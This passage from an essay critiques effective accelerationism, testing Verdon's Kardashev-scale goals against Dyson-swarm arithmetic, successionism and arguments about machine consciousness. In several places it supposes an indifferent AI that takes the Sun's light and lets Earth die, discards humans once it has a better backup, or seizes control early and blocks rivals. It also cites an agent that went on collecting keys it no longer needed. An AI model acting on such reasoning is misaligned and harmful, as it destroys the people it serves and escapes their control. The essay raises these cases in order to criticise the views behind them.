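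Verdon doesn't follow the advice himself. When Hsu asks what would happen if the "doomers" won, he says he would almost rather not think about it, then describes a world government that uses a single AI to control everyone. He says he would rather die than let that happen. He clearly thinks warning people about this outcome makes it less likely.

### Would a Dyson swarm relieve Earth?

Verdon suggests that people could "offload a lot of our computers" to a Dyson swarm and so put less stress on Earth's resources. He is right about a small swarm. A swarm that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would collect about 19 million times as much power as humanity uses. If its builders spread it evenly around the Sun, it would dim sunlight by only a millionth, and people would hardly notice the swarm as long as the builders didn't beam much of the power to Earth.

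The danger comes from continuing to expand, because a millionth of the Sun's output is only 20 doublings away from all of it. Verdon calls the climb up the Kardashev scale "our destiny" and doesn't name a point at which to stop. He also doesn't explain how people would make a swarm's owners let sunlight through to Earth, though this might be fairly easy to arrange while people still controlled the construction.

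### Many AIs instead of one

Verdon does take one danger from AI very seriously, which is that a single company, country or machine might become far more capable than the rest. He proposes spreading the technology through open-source software and giving everyone a right to own computing power, like the American right to own guns. If many AIs had similar abilities, none could dominate the others.

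This would make a takeover by one AI less likely. But competing owners would still need a shared limit on industry, and Verdon distrusts the central authority that might enforce it. He said on Manifold that some regulation of AI might be acceptable eventually, but that having none is best for now.

Equal abilities might not last, either. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. But if an AI's percentage growth rate rises as it gets larger, a small lead widens. For example, suppose the rate rises in proportion to size, and one AI starts out 10 per cent larger than another. By the time the smaller one has grown tenfold, the larger one has grown a hundredfold and is 11 times the smaller one's size.

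Buterin favours what he calls d/acc, in which the d stands mainly for "defensive" and "decentralised". a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes the aim as accelerating more carefully, so that nobody concentrates power and people don't lose control.

### "At peace with all these paths"

In the interview Hsu asks about people who don't care how impressive the machines become if humans disappear. Verdon says he understands this, because evolution made us want our genes and ideas to last. But he recommends looking at the whole contest from outside, and describes several possible futures:

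- Humans stay as they are, gradually become less fit for a changing world, and die out.
- They change their biology quickly, perhaps with AI to guide the genetic engineering.
- They merge with machines through wearable devices or brain implants.
- Purely synthetic minds, with no ties to humans, live on their own, perhaps in a "computer halo" that Elon Musk builds around the Sun.

He expects all of these to happen somewhere and says he is "just at peace with all these paths". His slogan, "accelerate or die", means that people who refuse new technology will lose out to those who adopt it.

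This is a kind of acceptance, but he isn't hoping for extinction. He tells Hsu that he wants people and machines to live in symbiosis, that the benefits of AI include longer and healthier human lives, and that there is no need to "leave our brains behind". He also calls living matter extremely rare and precious.

His comparison with evolution fits gradual, voluntary replacement better than extinction as a side effect. If people choose to change their bodies over several generations, the last unmodified human might die of old age surrounded by descendants. In side-effect extinction, everyone alive, including children, dies of heat, hunger or cold. Someone could accept gradual replacement and still do everything possible to prevent side-effect extinction.

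Verdon justifies his calm by claiming that nobody can stop these developments. But elsewhere in the interview he says that the world is "way more steerable than you think" and that e/acc changed American policy on AI. If a few people on Twitter could help speed up AI, others could presumably slow it down or redirect it. Even if an outcome were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good or give people a reason to hasten it.

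### Land, Moravec and Sutton

Writers outside e/acc have accepted the end of humanity much more openly. Nick Land, a British philosopher who developed his version of accelerationism in the 1990s, wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." He described capitalism as an artificial intelligence that invades from the future and has to assemble itself from "its enemy's resources". The enemy is humanity, so this resembles the argument that an AI would use people and their planet as raw material.

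*"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile account in Science and Culture Today, summarises an essay on Land by the philosopher Vincent Lê. Lê says Land thinks capitalism leads to human extinction because it creates a superintelligence. He also says that Land's ideas differ radically from what most people now call accelerationism. Jezos and Bayeslord credit Land with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Verdon told Manifold that he is "Landian" in this sense, but holding that view is far from accepting all of Land's predictions.

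Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec expressed it in warm, almost parental terms in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), describing intelligent machines as our offspring. He thought they might soon "displace us from existence", and that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we had nothing left to contribute. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes that quotation to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton does share the general view, but he was quoting Moravec in a 2023 talk on succession.

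In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable for four reasons: no government speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The last reason resembles premise 1 of the extinction argument. Sutton can therefore expect much the same future as writers who fear AI but disagree with them about whether it would be bad.

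A successionist still has to believe the successor is worth having. Moravec's machines carry on human culture, and in *Robot*, taxes on robot companies support people in comfort for a time. An indifferent AI might preserve nothing of ours except some engineering, and use the Sun's energy to calculate digits of pi. Moravec's reasons for accepting that machines will replace us don't apply to such an AI, though Land's view seems to allow for it.

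### What the Kardashev scale would reward

Verdon tells Hsu that e/acc measures progress by how much free energy civilisation captures and uses to maintain itself and grow. He calls this measure the Kardashev scale, and advises a young person choosing a career to follow its "gradient", the direction that helps humanity climb fastest. The astronomer Carl Sagan turned Kardashev's types into a continuous scale with a formula:

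K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10

P is a civilisation's power in watts. Humanity now scores 0.73, while a swarm that captured the Sun's whole output would score 2.06. Each additional point takes ten billion times as much power.

Suppose one complete swarm leaves Earth its sunlight and another doesn't. The smallest possible gap gives up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so it lowers the score by

−log₁₀(1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰)/10 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹

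The table gives the loss for larger gaps as well.

| What the swarm leaves uncollected | Share of the Sun's output | Loss on Sagan's scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the light that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| A simple gap that moves with Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A fixed ring along Earth's orbit | 0.7% | 0.0003 |
| Half of all sunlight | 50% | 0.03 |

With the smallest gap, the two swarms' scores differ only in the eleventh decimal place. The swarm that leaves Earth dark still scores higher, so anyone who judged outcomes by this scale alone would have to prefer it. An accelerationist could say so small a difference doesn't matter. In that case, a world with eight billion people and a world with none rank equally on the scale, and any reason to prefer the first has to come from something other than the scale.

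Adding all of humanity's current energy use to a complete swarm would raise the swarm's score by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The sunlight that falls on Earth counts for about 8,500 times as much on this scale as that energy use.

During construction, a delay lowers a civilisation's position on the scale far more than leaving Earth its light does. If industry doubles every year, a civilisation that starts a year late is 0.03 points behind until it finishes its swarm. That is more than a billion times the loss from the smallest gap that would keep Earth lit. Someone who followed the gradient closely would therefore object much more strongly to a pause for safety than to the gap.

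Under the formula, a solar system in which no person or machine uses any energy scores minus infinity, so an accelerationist who took it literally would avoid any extra risk of that outcome. But a solar system with a working swarm scores over 2, even if the swarm shades a lifeless Earth. Human extinction would therefore count as a catastrophe on this scale only if no machines were left running.

### What an accelerationist could answer

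As well as valuing power, Verdon says he wants to maximise the "coherence time" of civilisation, or how long it holds together. Humans might help by acting as a backup, because people on Earth could start again if a fault disabled every machine in the swarm. On this view, leaving a minimal gap in the swarm is worthwhile if human survival raises the total energy that civilisation will ever capture by more than about one part in two billion.

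This could easily be true while machines are new and unreliable. But the argument treats people as useful only as a backup, and an AI could later replace them with a better one, such as copies of itself on distant moons. People might also reduce its chances of lasting if they could build a rival.

Another possible answer is that civilisation benefits from variety. Jezos and Bayeslord cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says roughly that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They conclude that civilisation should keep many different ways of living and thinking so that it can adapt. Human minds and several million wild species would add a lot of variety to a solar system full of machines.

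But natural selection uses up the variety that Fisher's theorem describes. Suppose two groups start out equal, one growing by 10 per cent a year and the other by 20. After 50 years, the slower group falls from half the total to just over 1 per cent. If they compete for a fixed amount of sunlight, the slower group shrinks and may vanish. To keep humans for the sake of variety, someone would have to protect them from the competition that e/acc wants to encourage.

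Verdon also mentions how little power human brains need, and says people have hardly begun to explore what biology can do. He says the ultimate good is intelligence, which he calculates by multiplying a civilisation's power by the intelligence it gets from each watt. By this measure, efficient brains have some value, and the loss from sparing Earth looks trivial. Making the swarm's computers one part in two billion more efficient would make up for the lost light, but an AI could make that improvement and still take the light.

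The simplest answer is that biological minds matter for their own sake. Many self-described accelerationists support faster technology because they expect it to help people, so they would probably give this answer without hesitation. They could still treat energy as a sign of progress, but not as the only standard.

### Can physics tell us what to value?

The most common criticism of e/acc is that a fact about what happens doesn't show what ought to happen. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation makes the same objection, although it expresses sympathy with much of e/acc. It says AIs could arrange all the matter in the solar system into one intricate crystal, but asks what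 purpose that would serve. It adds that physics probably allows many stable futures, some better for people than others. For example, the laws of thermodynamics allow a swarm whether or not it leaves a gap for Earth.

Verdon replies that people who argue in ordinary language make assumptions without noticing, while physics gives everyone the same starting point. He mainly has in mind effective altruists who want to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. In his view, pain is only a rough signal that you may be about to die, and pleasure a rough signal of the opposite, so it makes more sense to aim directly at persistence. He compares critics who find this inhuman to those who objected when Galileo argued that the Earth was not the centre of the universe.

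The reply works against anyone who thinks that maximising pleasure is obviously right, since that view also needs a defence, but it doesn't show that persistence is the correct replacement. Pain may have evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, but that doesn't settle whether it matters. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet people who use contraception aren't mistaken about what they want. Galileo could support his case by observing the moons of Jupiter, but no observation would show that a longer-lasting civilisation is better than a happier one.

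An accelerationist could instead claim only that energy and persistence are worth having because they help with almost any goal. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and it is much easier to defend. But if energy is a means, capturing more of it is no reason to kill the people whose goals it was supposed to serve. The agent that kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest made a similar mistake by pursuing a means it no longer needed.

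It is also doubtful that England's work supports the description of nature that e/acc starts from. In 2013 he derived that a system that copies itself at rate g and falls apart at rate δ must produce at least ln(g/δ) units of entropy per copy. This minimum is higher for fast, durable replicators, but it doesn't imply that producing more entropy than the minimum gives them an advantage.

England's later theory of dissipative adaptation suggests that matter under a changing force can drift towards arrangements that have absorbed and dissipated a lot of energy. How far it drifts depends on where it starts and which arrangements it can easily reach. In 2021 England and colleagues reported that a group of small robots with flapping arms tended to settle into the patterns of movement that jostled them least. Neither the theory nor the experiment establishes a physical law favouring civilisations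 that use more energy.

Even if there were such a law, it would be odd to admire a system for turning free energy into entropy. The lifeless Moon absorbs more sunlight per square metre than Earth does and turns nearly all of it into heat. Verdon can answer that he means energy a system captures to maintain itself, but while that excludes the Moon, it would still include an indifferent AI with a Dyson swarm.

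### Would the successors be conscious?

Jezos and Bayeslord want to spread the "light of consciousness" as well as intelligence. If the machines were not conscious, they might run a vast and busy civilisation in which nothing was good or bad for anyone. Bostrom has compared such a society to a Disneyland with no children.

Effective accelerationists argue that consciousness appears naturally when intelligence becomes large and complex enough, and that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones. This would be true if consciousness did something useful that an unconscious system couldn't do as well or as efficiently. Consciousness may have been useful to animals, but machines might not need it, just as aeroplanes fly faster than birds without feathers.

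Scientific theories differ on whether machines could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, consciousness arises when a system shares information widely among its parts, which a computer could in principle do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the system, and ordinary digital computers would have almost no consciousness, however intelligent they were. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a superintelligence is conscious.

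A reader commenting on Hsu's announcement of the interview suggests that consciousness is essentially the ability to feel pleasure and pain, so people should ask whether machines can feel them. Verdon expects a serious debate about machine consciousness soon, partly because AI systems are beginning to keep memories. But he also tells Hsu that suffering isn't "an objective thing" in physics. If so, a measure based on physics can't distinguish a swarm full of happy minds from one full of miserable minds or one with no feeling minds.

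Competition might not remove unconscious machines even if they were less efficient, because an unconscious AI that took over the world first could prevent anyone from building a conscious competitor. It could then keep its swarm running for as long as the Sun lasted.
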